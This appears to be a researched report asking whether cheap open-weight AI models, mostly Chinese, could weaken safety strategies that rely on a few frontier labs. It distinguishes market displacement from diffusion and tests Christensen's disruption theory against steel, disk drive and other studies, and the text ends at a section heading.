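# Would cheap open AI models disrupt safety strategies that rely on a few frontier developers?

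## The question and the background it needs

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, subject to a licence. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access over the internet. In late 2026 the most capable models overall are closed, and they come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Companies that can build the strongest models are called frontier labs. Many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on there being only a few such labs, which this report calls frontier concentration, because a government then has few firms to inspect and a few chief executives can hold back a dangerous model.

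Cheap open-weight models, most of them Chinese, put this arrangement in question. The worry is a chain of four claims:

1. Cheap open-weight models become good enough for most of the work that people pay AI models to do.
2. They take important markets.
3. Frontier labs lose money, or their technical lead, or both.
4. Safety strategies that work through those labs lose their grip.

Business reporters have made the first three claims familiar. In July 2026 Axios, in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, reported that five Chinese open-weight models led the weekly usage table on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave the rest to OpenAI or Anthropic. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, said that a cheaper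 model can cost up to 50 times less on routine tasks. Axios also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell public shares, at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce. These are forecasts and impressions, some from people with a stake in open software. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and claims that open models have already reached frontier performance and that training a giant model no longer gives a company a lasting advantage.

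The fourth claim comes from people who think about policy. An essay in the journal Just Security makes it about American technology strategy in general. The essay argues that while the United States clearly led, it was reasonable to plan for a single frontier with access controlled at a manageable number of points, but that this time is passing.

None of the four claims guarantees the next. Open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited by Tech Policy Press, so a frontier lab could lose a lot of usage but much less revenue. A lab could also lose customers and keep its lead if investors or a rich parent company kept funding its research. The fourth claim could be true even if the second and third were false, and that possibility most needs explaining.

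### Weights, training, inference and tokens

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what it does with the text it receives. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model reproduces the patterns in the text. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts.

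Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is far cheaper than training it. *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history of these models by the software consultancy Scott Logic, explains that running a model requires its weights and design but not its training data. So when a developer publishes the weights, others can use the model without paying the enormous cost of training it. They pay only for the computers that run it.

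Tokens are the units in which models read and write, usually a word or a piece of one. By Scott Logic's figures, 100,000 tokens fill about 200 A4 pages, or about 500 tokens a page. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) puts China's daily use at more than 500 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion pages at that rate. Companies that sell inference charge by the token, and commonly charge more for output than for input. Because prices per token vary so much between models, a model's share of all tokens can differ widely from its share of all spending.

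"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", although the press often uses them interchangeably. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access. At one end, outsiders cannot use a model at all. Next are models that people can use only through an app or a programming interface (an API), sometimes with the option of fine-tuning, which means extra training for a particular purpose. Models with downloadable weights come after that, and at the far end are the few whose developers also release the training data and code without restrictions. With most "open" models, the developer releases only the weights, and may restrict their use. Meta, for instance, attached what it calls limited commercial terms to its newest open release.

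Two consequences of releasing a model's weights matter more for safety than the licence does. First, nobody can recall the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that a hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but a determined person can find another. Second, the developer can no longer repair the model for everyone. If Anthropic finds a fault in a closed model, it can fix the model on its own servers for every customer. Moonshot AI can publish a corrected version of an open model, but cannot make anyone install it.

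### Who makes which kind

The closed developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Axios's *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that all three still depend on selling access to closed models. The best-known open developers are Chinese: Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models; DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025; Z.ai, which makes GLM; and the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Moonshot put the weights of its newest flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In the United States, Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, calling it the most capable US open-weight model to date (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

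Some companies combine open and closed approaches. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access as closed labs do, and sold so many after announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026 that it ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers within three days. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, interprets the planned release of the model's weights partly as a way for other companies' computers to handle the demand that Moonshot's could not.

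### Open, cheap and small are three different things

The leading open models are far too large to run on a home computer, though the phrase "cheap open models" may suggest otherwise. Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3*, the technical summary the company published with the weights. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading closed models at the time. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) gives K3's API price as a third of Fable 5's.

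A design called mixture of experts helps make a model this size cheap. Much of K3 consists of 896 blocks, or "experts", but each token passes through only 16 of them, so each step uses about 104 billion parameters. The computation per token, and with it a good part of the running cost, depends on that number, but memory has to hold all the parameters. Moonshot stores them at roughly four bits each, which takes about 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than any laptop has.

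Meta's Muse Spark Open is smaller, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta says it can run on two Apple Mac Studios, which are expensive desktop computers, with a combined terabyte of memory. The smaller of OpenAI's two open models can run on a laptop, since its roughly 20 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes at four bits each. Hobbyists were running models on laptops as early as 2023, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked and someone soon got a version working on an ordinary MacBook.

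Open models are not always very cheap. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July 2026, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. Closed developers also sell small, cheap models.

Price, openness and size matter for different reasons. A low price might draw customers away from frontier labs. Openness means that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. Size determines who can run the model without help, and nearly everyone except governments, large companies and well-funded groups would need a hosting firm to run a 1.4-terabyte model.

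### Displacement and diffusion

Market displacement means that frontier labs lose customers and revenue to cheaper models. Diffusion means that a capability becomes available to many people. Either can happen without the other, and they damage different safety strategies, though writers on the subject often treat them as one event.

To see the effect of diffusion alone, suppose that every business with a Claude contract renews it. In the same month, someone downloads an open model about as capable as the previous year's closed models. They retrain it to remove its safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues describe as much easier with open weights, and use it to plan attacks on computer networks. Market shares have not changed, but a strategy that relied on the developer to refuse such requests and watch for suspicious accounts has failed.

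To see the effect of displacement alone, imagine that thousands of firms move their customer service from a closed model to Muse Spark Open, which they rent from Together AI or Fireworks AI, two of the companies that Meta lists as offering it. The frontier labs would lose income, and oversight would move from the developer to the host. The hosts are identifiable businesses with customer records, so a government could require them to monitor use, refuse certain customers and run only models that have passed safety tests. These rules would not reach people who download the weights and run the model without a host, and they would work better for larger models.

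Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relied on much the same distinction in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. He opposed the ban in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that it would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the people who would attempt those are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. In this report's terms, the ban would slow displacement but not diffusion. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, but on this point he was arguing against that interest.

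AI capabilities can spread widely even if open-weight models don't surpass closed ones. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) derives this from diminishing returns. If each increase in scale brings less improvement than the last, the advantage of very large models over modest ones shrinks, and people with little money or computing power end up with something close to the frontier. Kimi K3 fits this theory poorly, because Moonshot approached the frontier with a very large model.

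### The strategies at risk, and why the question is live

Governments have written rules for the few developers that train models with enormous amounts of computation, assuming that dangerous models will come from them. Labs use safeguards such as refusals, account monitoring and central fixes, which work only while the developer alone holds the weights. Some plans also rely on lead time. Leading labs would withhold a dangerous capability, or give defenders early access to it, so that society could prepare before open models catch up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes that lead as only a few months, and a lab that is losing customers may be less willing to wait.

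Other controls do not depend on having few developers. Amodei's statement supports three: limits on sales of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for building checks into hardware because chips are physical objects that an inspector can find, whereas weights spread like encryption software.

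Some people think AI would be no less safe if frontier development were less concentrated. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that a handful of closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", and that outside researchers find and fix more faults when they can examine a model directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also lists giving more people influence over AI among the benefits of releasing weights.

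Google and OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic did not. OpenAI signed even though its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written days earlier that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed four days later with the signatures of 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (Willison, 2026).

People who plan for advanced AI had been arguing about the omission of open models for at least a year by then. A 2025 forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, complained that the best-known forecasts leave out or play down open models and place nearly all the important events inside one or two closed labs. The post suggested that a deliberate slowdown by those labs might even raise some risks, since the world would spend longer exposed to open models before stronger defences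 arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake humans within a few years, replied with an expectation he said he was not confident in. He expected that by the time a minor lab had released an equivalent of a leading lab's dangerous model, the leading labs would have far stronger systems guarding against its misuse. That answer assumes that progress at the frontier becomes extremely fast and that the leading labs stay ahead.

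## How disruptive innovation is supposed to work

People who expect cheap open models to take the frontier labs' markets usually rely on the work of Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who set out the theory of disruptive innovation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He wanted to know why admired companies collapse. *The Opportunity and Threat of Disruptive Technologies* (Christensen, 2002) starts with the makers of minicomputers, the mid-sized business machines of the 1970s and 1980s. Digital Equipment, the most celebrated of them, began to collapse around 1988, along with Data General, Prime and Wang. Journalists blamed managers they had previously praised. Christensen doubted that the managers of all these firms had become incompetent at once, and came to think that the firms failed because they were well run.

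Christensen looked for the cause in the disk drive industry because its product generations were so short. His team recorded the components of every drive ever sold, which showed when each of 116 new technologies appeared. Of these, 111 made good drives better for existing customers. He called these sustaining innovations, and the established leaders came out ahead on all of them, however hard the engineering was. The other five technologies produced drives that were worse by the usual measures, and each time the leading company failed to survive into the next generation. The theory grew out of this contrast, though critics dispute how he counted winners and losers.

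In Christensen's explanation, customers can use slightly more performance each year, but companies improve their products faster than that because they pursue the most demanding buyers, who bring the highest profit margins. Eventually the product is better than an ordinary customer needs, which Christensen calls overshoot. In the mid-1980s, people typing on a personal computer had to wait for the Intel chip to catch up. By 2004, Intel was selling chips that were far faster than most office workers needed.

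Overshoot makes room for a worse product. An entrant sells something cheaper or simpler to people the leaders barely care about, then improves it at the same fast pace until ordinary customers find it good enough and switch. The leaders usually see this coming and have the skill to copy the entrant, but they lack a financial reason to do so. In a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), Christensen described the choice Digital faced. A typical Digital machine sold for about $250,000, and the company needed gross margins of about 45%. Some of its staff proposed better machines that would sell for $500,000 at margins of 60%. Others proposed personal computers, which Digital's customers could not use and which would sell for $2,000 at margins of 40% in the best years, falling towards 20%. Any sensible manager would have funded the bigger machines. Andy Grove, the chairman of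 Intel, told Christensen that "disruptive technology" was therefore the wrong name, since the technology was trivial and the problem was its effect on the leaders' business model.

The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, calls overshoot a side-show, because a firm could serve its customers perfectly and still be disrupted.

### Steel, from reinforcing bar to beams

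Christensen's best-known example is the steel minimill. A traditional, or integrated, steel mill costs billions of dollars to build. A minimill melts scrap in an electric furnace and makes steel of the same quality for about 20% less. When minimills became practical in the mid-1960s, their steel was poor, and only buyers of reinforcing bar, or rebar, would take it. Builders bury rebar in concrete, so its specifications are loose.

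The integrated mills earned gross margins of only about 7% on rebar and were happy to drop it. They closed the lines or refitted them for better products, and their average margins rose. The minimills also did well for a time. Their rivals' high costs kept the price up, so a firm that could make rebar 20% more cheaply kept the difference as profit. In about 1975, the last integrated mill left the rebar market and the price fell by 20%, because the low-cost producers had only each other to compete with. (Christensen dated the collapse to 1979 in the 2004 talk.) To make money again, the minimills had to find another market with a high-cost competitor.

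The minimills moved up to angle iron and to thicker bar and rod, where the integrated mills' margins were about 12%. The integrated mills left that market too, the last of them in 1984, and the price again fell by 20%. The next market was structural beams, where margins were about 18% and the market was three times the size of those the minimills had already taken. Minimills could not roll beams to specification in the early 1980s, but they learned how, and by Christensen's account they had driven U.S. Steel out of beams by 1992 and Bethlehem Steel by 1996. Nucor, the most successful minimill company, built a mill for sheet steel at Crawfordsville. ASM International, a society for materials engineers, describes that plant and Nucor's beam mill in Arkansas as the start of serious inroads into the integrated companies' main business.

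At each step, both sides reported higher margins, because the integrated mills dropped their worst products and those were the best the minimills had yet made. Christensen said in 2001 that no integrated company in North America or Europe had yet succeeded with its own minimill, although the technology was simple and the saving was obvious. Michael Raynor, Christensen's co-author on *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), compares the revenues of U.S. Steel and Nucor in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. In 1966 U.S. Steel had $4.4 billion and Nucor had $21 million, but in 2012 Nucor was very slightly ahead, at $19.4 billion.

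### Where a disruptor can start

Christensen and Raynor distinguish two starting points, which they call footholds. Minimills had a low-end foothold, meaning that they sold to the least demanding customers in an existing market. Discount shops did the same. *Foundations for Growth*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that Christensen co-wrote, shows why the incumbents retreated. A department store made a gross margin of 40% and sold its whole stock three times a year, so it earned 120% a year on the money tied up in stock. A discounter made 23% but sold its stock more than five times a year, for nearly the same return. If the department store had matched the discounter's prices on paint and toys, it would have earned 23% three times, or about 70%. By giving the floor space to cosmetics instead, it could earn 150%.

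A company gains a new-market foothold by selling to people who previously bought no such product. The companies that made vacuum tubes, the bulky components inside early radios and televisions, all took licences to use the transistor and spent heavily trying to make it powerful enough for large sets. Sony put transistors in a pocket radio in 1955 and sold it to teenagers, who put up with terrible sound because their alternative was no radio. By the mid-1960s transistors could run large sets too, and the tube makers' business collapsed within about three years. Products that start this way don't have to be cheap or low-quality. Raynor's example is the early mobile phone, which cost far more than a landline phone but did something a landline phone could not.

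A low-end attack also fails if the incumbents can't afford to give up the low end. Christensen noted that most discount airlines that flew the same routes as the big American carriers lasted about four years, because the big carriers needed the passengers in the cheap seats to cover their costs and so had to fight for them. Intel chose to fight when rivals cut its share of chips for entry-level computers from 90% to 30% in 18 months. It gave its cheap Celeron chip to a separate unit that could accept a $70 price, and it won back the low end.

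In 2015 Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald returned to the definition in the Harvard Business Review because they thought people were using "disruptive" for any startup that shook up an industry. Christensen did not count Uber as disruptive, as Hutt (2016) reported for the World Economic Forum. Uber had neither foothold, because it began with people who already took taxis, in a city that had plenty of them, and its riders generally thought the service was as good as a taxi or better. Netflix did count, as Fortune (2015) also reported. It began by sending DVDs by post, which didn't suit the typical video-shop customer, who wanted a film that evening, and it won those customers only later, with streaming.

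"Disruptive" in this sense describes the route a company takes, not how much it harms its competitors. Uber badly hurt taxi firms without being disruptive, while mobile phones were disruptive even though, as Raynor points out, no major American landline company went bankrupt because of them. Cheap AI models could likewise ruin a frontier lab by some other route, or follow Christensen's route and leave the labs in business.

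### The case for applying it to AI

*AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) compares AI models to steel. OpenAI is serving demanding corporate customers and Anthropic is building trust with regulated industries. Dubach thinks both strategies suit their current customers but may be exactly wrong for the next five years, because cheap models will take the simple work and then move up to harder work. His main example, in March 2026, was Qwen 3.5-35B, a small Alibaba model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. In Alibaba's own tests, it matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks. Alibaba charged $0.10 per million input tokens for a hosted version in the same family, while Anthropic charged $3.00 for Sonnet. Dubach adds that customers can change models by editing two lines of code, because nearly every supplier accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

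In *Why Open Source Eventually Wins the AI Market*, the Substack writer crawdp applies a later part of Christensen's work to AI. Christensen argued that while a product is not yet good enough, companies that design all its parts together win because they get the most performance. Once it is more than good enough, customers start to care about speed, price and choice, and different firms supply its parts as standard modules. crawdp thinks AI has reached that point. In 2023 a company building a coding assistant had to design it around one lab's model. Now it can combine an open-weight model with a separate hosting firm and separate security tools, and replace the model whenever a better or cheaper one appears.

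That is a fair description of how easily software developers can now swap models, but it doesn't establish overshoot, where models are better than customers need. crawdp's evidence is that Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, beat Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a difficult coding benchmark at about a sixth of the price per token. This shows that the open model had caught up on the benchmark, but not whether customers already had all the coding ability they could use. *Foundations for Growth* has a better test, which applies to one tier of customers at a time. If a company can improve the product and get them to pay more for it, those customers are not yet overserved and nobody can disrupt that tier from below. Some AI customers are probably overserved and others are not. Someone sorting support emails may gain nothing from a stronger model, while a software team may pay three times as much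 for one that makes fewer mistakes.

### Disruption or commoditisation?

Kimi K3 doesn't fit the strict definition well. It came close to the best closed models in Moonshot's tests, and it competes for programmers who already use Claude and GPT. It is improving at the same things as the closed models and is judged on the same benchmarks. A minimill company following this strategy would have started by making beams. Christensen expected incumbents to win this kind of contest because they have more resources and every reason to use them. He admitted there were exceptions, and he could not explain why EMC, a data storage company, had beaten IBM with a product that was simply better.

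The cost advantage is also different. Minimills were cheaper because they used a process that the integrated mills had not adopted and that did not suit their existing plants. Open and closed developers build much the same kind of model on much the same kind of chip, and a frontier lab can read Moonshot's technical report and copy whatever saves money. The steel comparison does hold for developers that train by distillation, since they rely on a model that someone else spent more to train, much as minimills relied on scrap from steel that someone else had made from ore.

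Frontier labs might not retreat from cheap work. Like the department store, a lab short of computing power would have a reason to move upmarket, because chips that answer cheap queries can't serve customers who pay more. But training a model costs the same however many people use it, which gives the lab a reason to keep as many customers as it can, as the big airlines did. The labs still sell small models, so they have not abandoned the low end.

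Commoditisation describes fast imitators better than disruption does. Christensen gave two signs of it. Customers stop paying extra for a better version, and they can no longer tell one company's product from another's. Open weights take the second sign to an extreme, because two hosting firms that run Muse Spark Open are selling the output of the same file. Apart from speed and reliability, they have little to compete on except price. The minimills were in the same position after the last integrated mill left the rebar market, so commoditisation hurts cheap suppliers too.

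Christensen thought that disruption moves profit to a neighbouring layer of the industry, where the product is still not good enough. IBM once had 70% of the computer industry's sales and 95% of its profit. It then bought the chip and operating system for its personal computer from Intel and Microsoft, and the profit went to them. Dubach expects the money in AI to go to Nvidia, cloud companies and firms that build specialised products on top of models. He acknowledges that Apple is evidence against his view, since it sells about a fifth of the world's smartphones but takes more than 80% of the operating profit, despite competition from cheap Android phones. He doubts that a frontier lab can copy Apple, because a customer can replace a model in an afternoon.

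The strict theory fits small models better than it fits K3. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records over the internet, or a hobbyist with no budget, can run Qwen 3.5-35B on a single graphics card but cannot use a better model that exists only on Anthropic's servers. Both would otherwise buy nothing, and like Sony's teenagers they will accept an inferior product. If such models keep improving, some paying customers may eventually find them good enough too.

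Disruption and fast imitation affect frontier labs differently. An integrated steel mill that gave up rebar did not win that market back, and it already faced competition in the next tier of products. A lab facing fast imitators can keep charging a premium as long as it keeps producing abilities that nobody else has, but each premium lasts only until an open model catches up. If that takes four months, the lab has about four months to earn back what the advance cost.

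## What researchers found when they tested the theory

In *What Is Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) called disruption theory a powerful tool for predicting which newcomers to an industry will succeed. If they were right, it should help us judge whether developers such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba will take the frontier labs' markets. Other researchers have re-examined the examples in Christensen's books, and some have compared forecasts with what happened later.

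### Seventy-seven cases from Christensen's own books

The best-known test of the theory is *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), by Andrew King, then a professor at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, and Baljir Baatartogtokh, a graduate student at the University of British Columbia. Christensen had answered earlier statistical critics by saying that their measures were too crude and that close study of cases would support him. King and Baatartogtokh therefore listed all 77 examples in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and *The Innovator's Solution*, found at least one expert on each, and asked whether the case met four conditions drawn from the books.

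The experts answered anonymously, and the interviewers did not mention disruption until the end, to avoid biasing the answers. The researchers scored the cases generously. If two experts disagreed about whether a case met a condition, the case passed on that condition. An incumbent counted as having "floundered" if it had lost significant market share, a looser standard than Christensen and Raynor's description of disruptors crushing their rivals.

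| Condition | Cases that met it | Cases that did not | An example that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 24 | Local butchers had worked the same way for decades before the big meatpackers replaced them |
| The improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 | 60 | Hand-drawn animation was too expensive, not too good |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 30 | Accreditation rules limited how much American law schools could teach online |
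| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 29 | Department stores and catalogue sellers coexisted |

Only seven cases, or 9%, met all four conditions. Salesforce.com, Intuit's QuickBooks and Amazon.com were among the good fits.

Later accounts disagree about how many experts took part. Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* and Hill's *Cracks In The Foundation Of Disruptive Innovation* (2015) give 79, while King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) gives 82. The right number is almost certainly 79. King and Hill quote the same breakdown: 58% academics, 18% authors of book-length histories, 10% financial analysts and 14% people who had worked in the industries. Groups of 46, 14, 8 and 11 people round to those percentages and add up to 79, whereas no whole number of people out of 82 rounds to 58%. Either way, there was roughly one expert per case, so one person's opinion probably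 decided many of the scores.

King and Baatartogtokh's experts found no overshoot in 60 cases, too many for a few mistaken judgments to change the overall result. When the interviewers asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before endoscopy, a doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" King and Baatartogtokh had expected to find overshoot at least in computing, but their experts mostly disagreed. Chips got faster very quickly, but companies often used the extra speed to make computers easier for beginners, as Apple did when it gave the first Macintosh a powerful processor to run its graphical screen. Office networks got faster too, and customers found uses for the extra capacity.

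The researchers applied a demanding test by asking whether improvement had exceeded what *most* customers could use. The minimills needed only the buyers of rebar to be overserved. The count of seventeen may therefore leave out cases where some group of customers was ready for something cheaper. But Christensen and Raynor had made a broader claim, that a company serving mainstream customers well today will probably overshoot them in future, and the experts rejected this for most of the list.

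Incumbents often lost ground without having made their products too good. They floundered in 48 cases and had overshot in only 17, so this happened in at least 31.

### Other reasons incumbents lose

King and Baatartogtokh did not propose a rival theory, but some patterns kept coming up in their interviews. One was the cost of old commitments, and their main example was steel, which was also Christensen's favourite. While trade barriers protected American steelmakers, their managers agreed to labour contracts with expensive health care and pensions. When the barriers fell, a shrinking workforce had to support a growing number of retirees. When a Fortune writer asked Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, whether he could have saved Bethlehem Steel, he said, "I don't think Christ could have done it." The minimills may still have climbed from rebar to beams just as Christensen described,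 but these commitments give a different reason for the integrated mills' failure to fight back, since Bethlehem would still have owed the pensions if it had built a minimill.

In at least 40% of the cases, large scale had become a bigger advantage, which left room for fewer companies. Railways and ice-cooled wagons let a few huge meatpacking plants supply most of the country. Online selling had a similar effect on bookshops. One business school professor said that Borders needed all its customers and could not cover its fixed costs once Amazon began to take some of them. Frontier labs are in a comparable position because of their fixed training costs. In some markets, being large also attracts more customers. Buyers chose Microsoft's DOS because they expected everyone else to choose it, and better operating systems could not break into the market. Frontier labs probably have less of this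 protection, if customers can swap models as easily as Dubach thinks.

In at least 30% of the cases, newcomers won partly because there were so many of them. After the Second World War, new highways drew hundreds of restaurant chains to the roadside. Older chains entered this market just as readily, and some, such as Dairy Queen, survived. But the newcomers together tried far more ideas, and two of those became McDonald's and Burger King. Similarly, any single open-weight developer may have poor odds against OpenAI, while the odds that at least one of them does well are much better.

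These explanations led King and Baatartogtokh to give different advice from Christensen's. Christensen urged threatened companies to compete for the new market, through a separate unit if necessary. King and Baatartogtokh told managers to work out first what winning would be worth, then look for the most profitable use of their existing abilities, and consider working with the newcomer. Disney, for example, cooperated with Pixar on computer animation and eventually bought it.

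King's later essay discusses Kodak, which was not one of the 77 cases. Christensen worked with Kodak on its response to digital photography and praised the result. For a time Kodak was the largest maker of digital cameras in North America, with 28% of the market. It still went bankrupt, because digital cameras earned narrow margins and needed no film. Its rival Fujifilm made some cameras too, but used its knowledge of chemicals and thin films to make other products, such as coatings for flat screens. By 2017 Fujifilm was a $21 billion business that got about 5% of its revenue from digital cameras.

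One of the experts, who directed a research programme on corporate strategy, said that managers make the right choice on average. Firms that can compete in a new technology tend to adopt it, while weaker ones make what money they can from the old business as it declines. Retreat can therefore be a sound decision, and if a frontier lab stopped selling cheap inference, that alone would not show that its managers had missed the threat.

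### The quarrel over disk drives

A year before King and Baatartogtokh published, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore argued in the New Yorker that Christensen's handpicked case studies could not support predictions (*The Disruption Machine*, June 2014). She re-examined his accounts of disk drives, mechanical excavators, department stores and steel, and found facts in each that did not fit, according to Slate's *Clayton Christensen and Disruptive Innovation* (2014). Seagate, which Christensen had presented as a typical victim of disruption, was still a leading disk drive company. WGBH's *Disrupt This* (2020) recounts her objection that Christensen's account of steel ignored the effects of labour disputes, a criticism close to King and Baatartogtokh's point about pensions.

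Seagate's history partly supports both sides. A disk drive specialist told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate did overlook the value of 3.5-inch drives and lost its leadership for a while, much as Christensen said. But the specialist also thought that Seagate and other established firms responded effectively to most such threats. Whether Seagate seems to have been a victim of disruption therefore depends on whether the account ends at the bottom of its slump or a few years later. *Critiquing the Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, also criticized Christensen's choice of end dates.

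Christensen's public response to Lepore's essay was angry and not very detailed. According to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*, he called it "a criminal act of dishonesty". He also told Bloomberg Businessweek that it was hardly his fault if people overused the word "disruption". In a longer reply for Deloitte, Raynor said that the theory had matured through years of criticism, and that Lepore belonged to a movement that wanted to discredit it instead of correcting its flaws.

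The economist Mitsuru Igami used much better data on the same industry to study a narrower question, why established drive makers were slow to move to each new, smaller size of drive. The 2013 draft of his study uses records covering 178 manufacturers over 23 years and five sizes of drive, from 14 inches down to 2.5. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size. Those that did were roughly two years behind the newcomers, and those that never moved gradually disappeared as demand for the old drives shrank.

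Economists have a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from 5.25-inch drives. A 3.5-inch drive would earn it $80 million, but would also cannibalise $50 million of its existing profit by drawing buyers away from the old drive. Launching the new drive is then worth only $30 million to the firm, while a newcomer with no old drives to lose gains the full $80 million. But if rivals are about to launch 3.5-inch drives anyway, the incumbent will lose the $50 million whatever it does, so launching is worth $80 million to it as well. That gives it a reason to pre-empt the newcomers. Development costs matter too, and an old firm might develop the drive more cheaply than a new one, or less cheaply if it has grown slow and bureaucratic.

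Igami built a model that included all three forces. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers swapped old drives for new ones. From this he worked out what each firm would earn with any given number of competitors. He then estimated the one-off cost of launching a new drive by finding the figure that best explained when firms launched, held back or quit. With the model fitted, he could remove one motive at a time and see how much of the gap between incumbents and newcomers remained.

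In the published version of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) concludes that cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap. It outweighed the established firms' strong motive to pre-empt rivals and their substantial cost advantage over newcomers in launching a new drive. If poor organisation had made the established firms slow, Igami would have expected to find high launch costs, but he found the opposite.

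Christensen was right that capable companies moved late in the industry where the theory began. Igami's explanation is close to Christensen's story about Digital Equipment, whose managers compared margins and sensibly chose the bigger machines. It is harder to reconcile with the claim in *The Innovator's Solution* that disruption paralyses industry leaders, since the drive makers in Igami's model know what is coming and wait because it is more profitable.

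A frontier lab faces the same calculation when it prices a small model that might take customers from its expensive one. If an open-weight model is going to take those customers anyway, the lab has much less reason to hold back. In the 2013 draft, Igami also simulated a ban on foreign drives and found that it would discourage innovation and hurt consumers. That is at least a caution for Americans who want to ban Chinese open-weight models, though disk drives in the 1990s are weak evidence about AI.

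### Replies to the 77-case test

MIT Sloan Management Review printed several responses to King and Baatartogtokh in its next issue. The sharpest, by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School, appears in *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman). He objected that scholars had already tested the theory in more than 40 articles, that it has more than four elements, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries.

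The complaint about the number of experts is fair. The other two help Christensen less than Vázquez Sampere seems to think. Adding any further conditions the theory has could only reduce the number of cases that meet all of them. He also cites the January 2006 issue of the *Journal of Product Innovation Management* as evidence of thorough testing, but that issue includes an article titled *Disruptive Innovation: In Need of Better Theory*.

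Martin Bienenstock, a lawyer at Proskauer Rose, also rejected King and Baatartogtokh's conclusions. Ezra Zuckerman of the MIT Sloan School of Management asked whether the most important parts of the theory might be ones that neither its supporters nor its critics emphasise. Christensen's side has tended to say that people misread the theory, and Christensen (2018), writing with colleagues in the *Journal of Management Studies*, repeated that its core concepts "remain widely misunderstood".

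The economist Joshua Gans, who considers overshoot a side issue, proposed a different way of counting. He argued on Digitopoly that the theory concerns well-run companies that are busy improving their products, so the 24 cases without such companies should be excluded. He would then ignore overshoot and count how many of the other 53 incumbents suffered a blow from which they never recovered. The published totals show only that between 24 and 48 of those 53 floundered, which is a weaker standard than never recovering.

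Baatartogtokh replied under Gans's post that overshoot should stay, because Christensen used it to explain why incumbents leave a gap for entrants. He added that Christensen and Raynor had picked the 77 cases themselves, which made the sample about as favourable to the theory as possible.

Gans and Baatartogtokh were partly asking different questions. Gans asked whether successful companies fall to newcomers they could have beaten, and some do. Baatartogtokh asked whether successful companies fall in the way Christensen described, and they usually don't.

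### Can anyone forecast with it?

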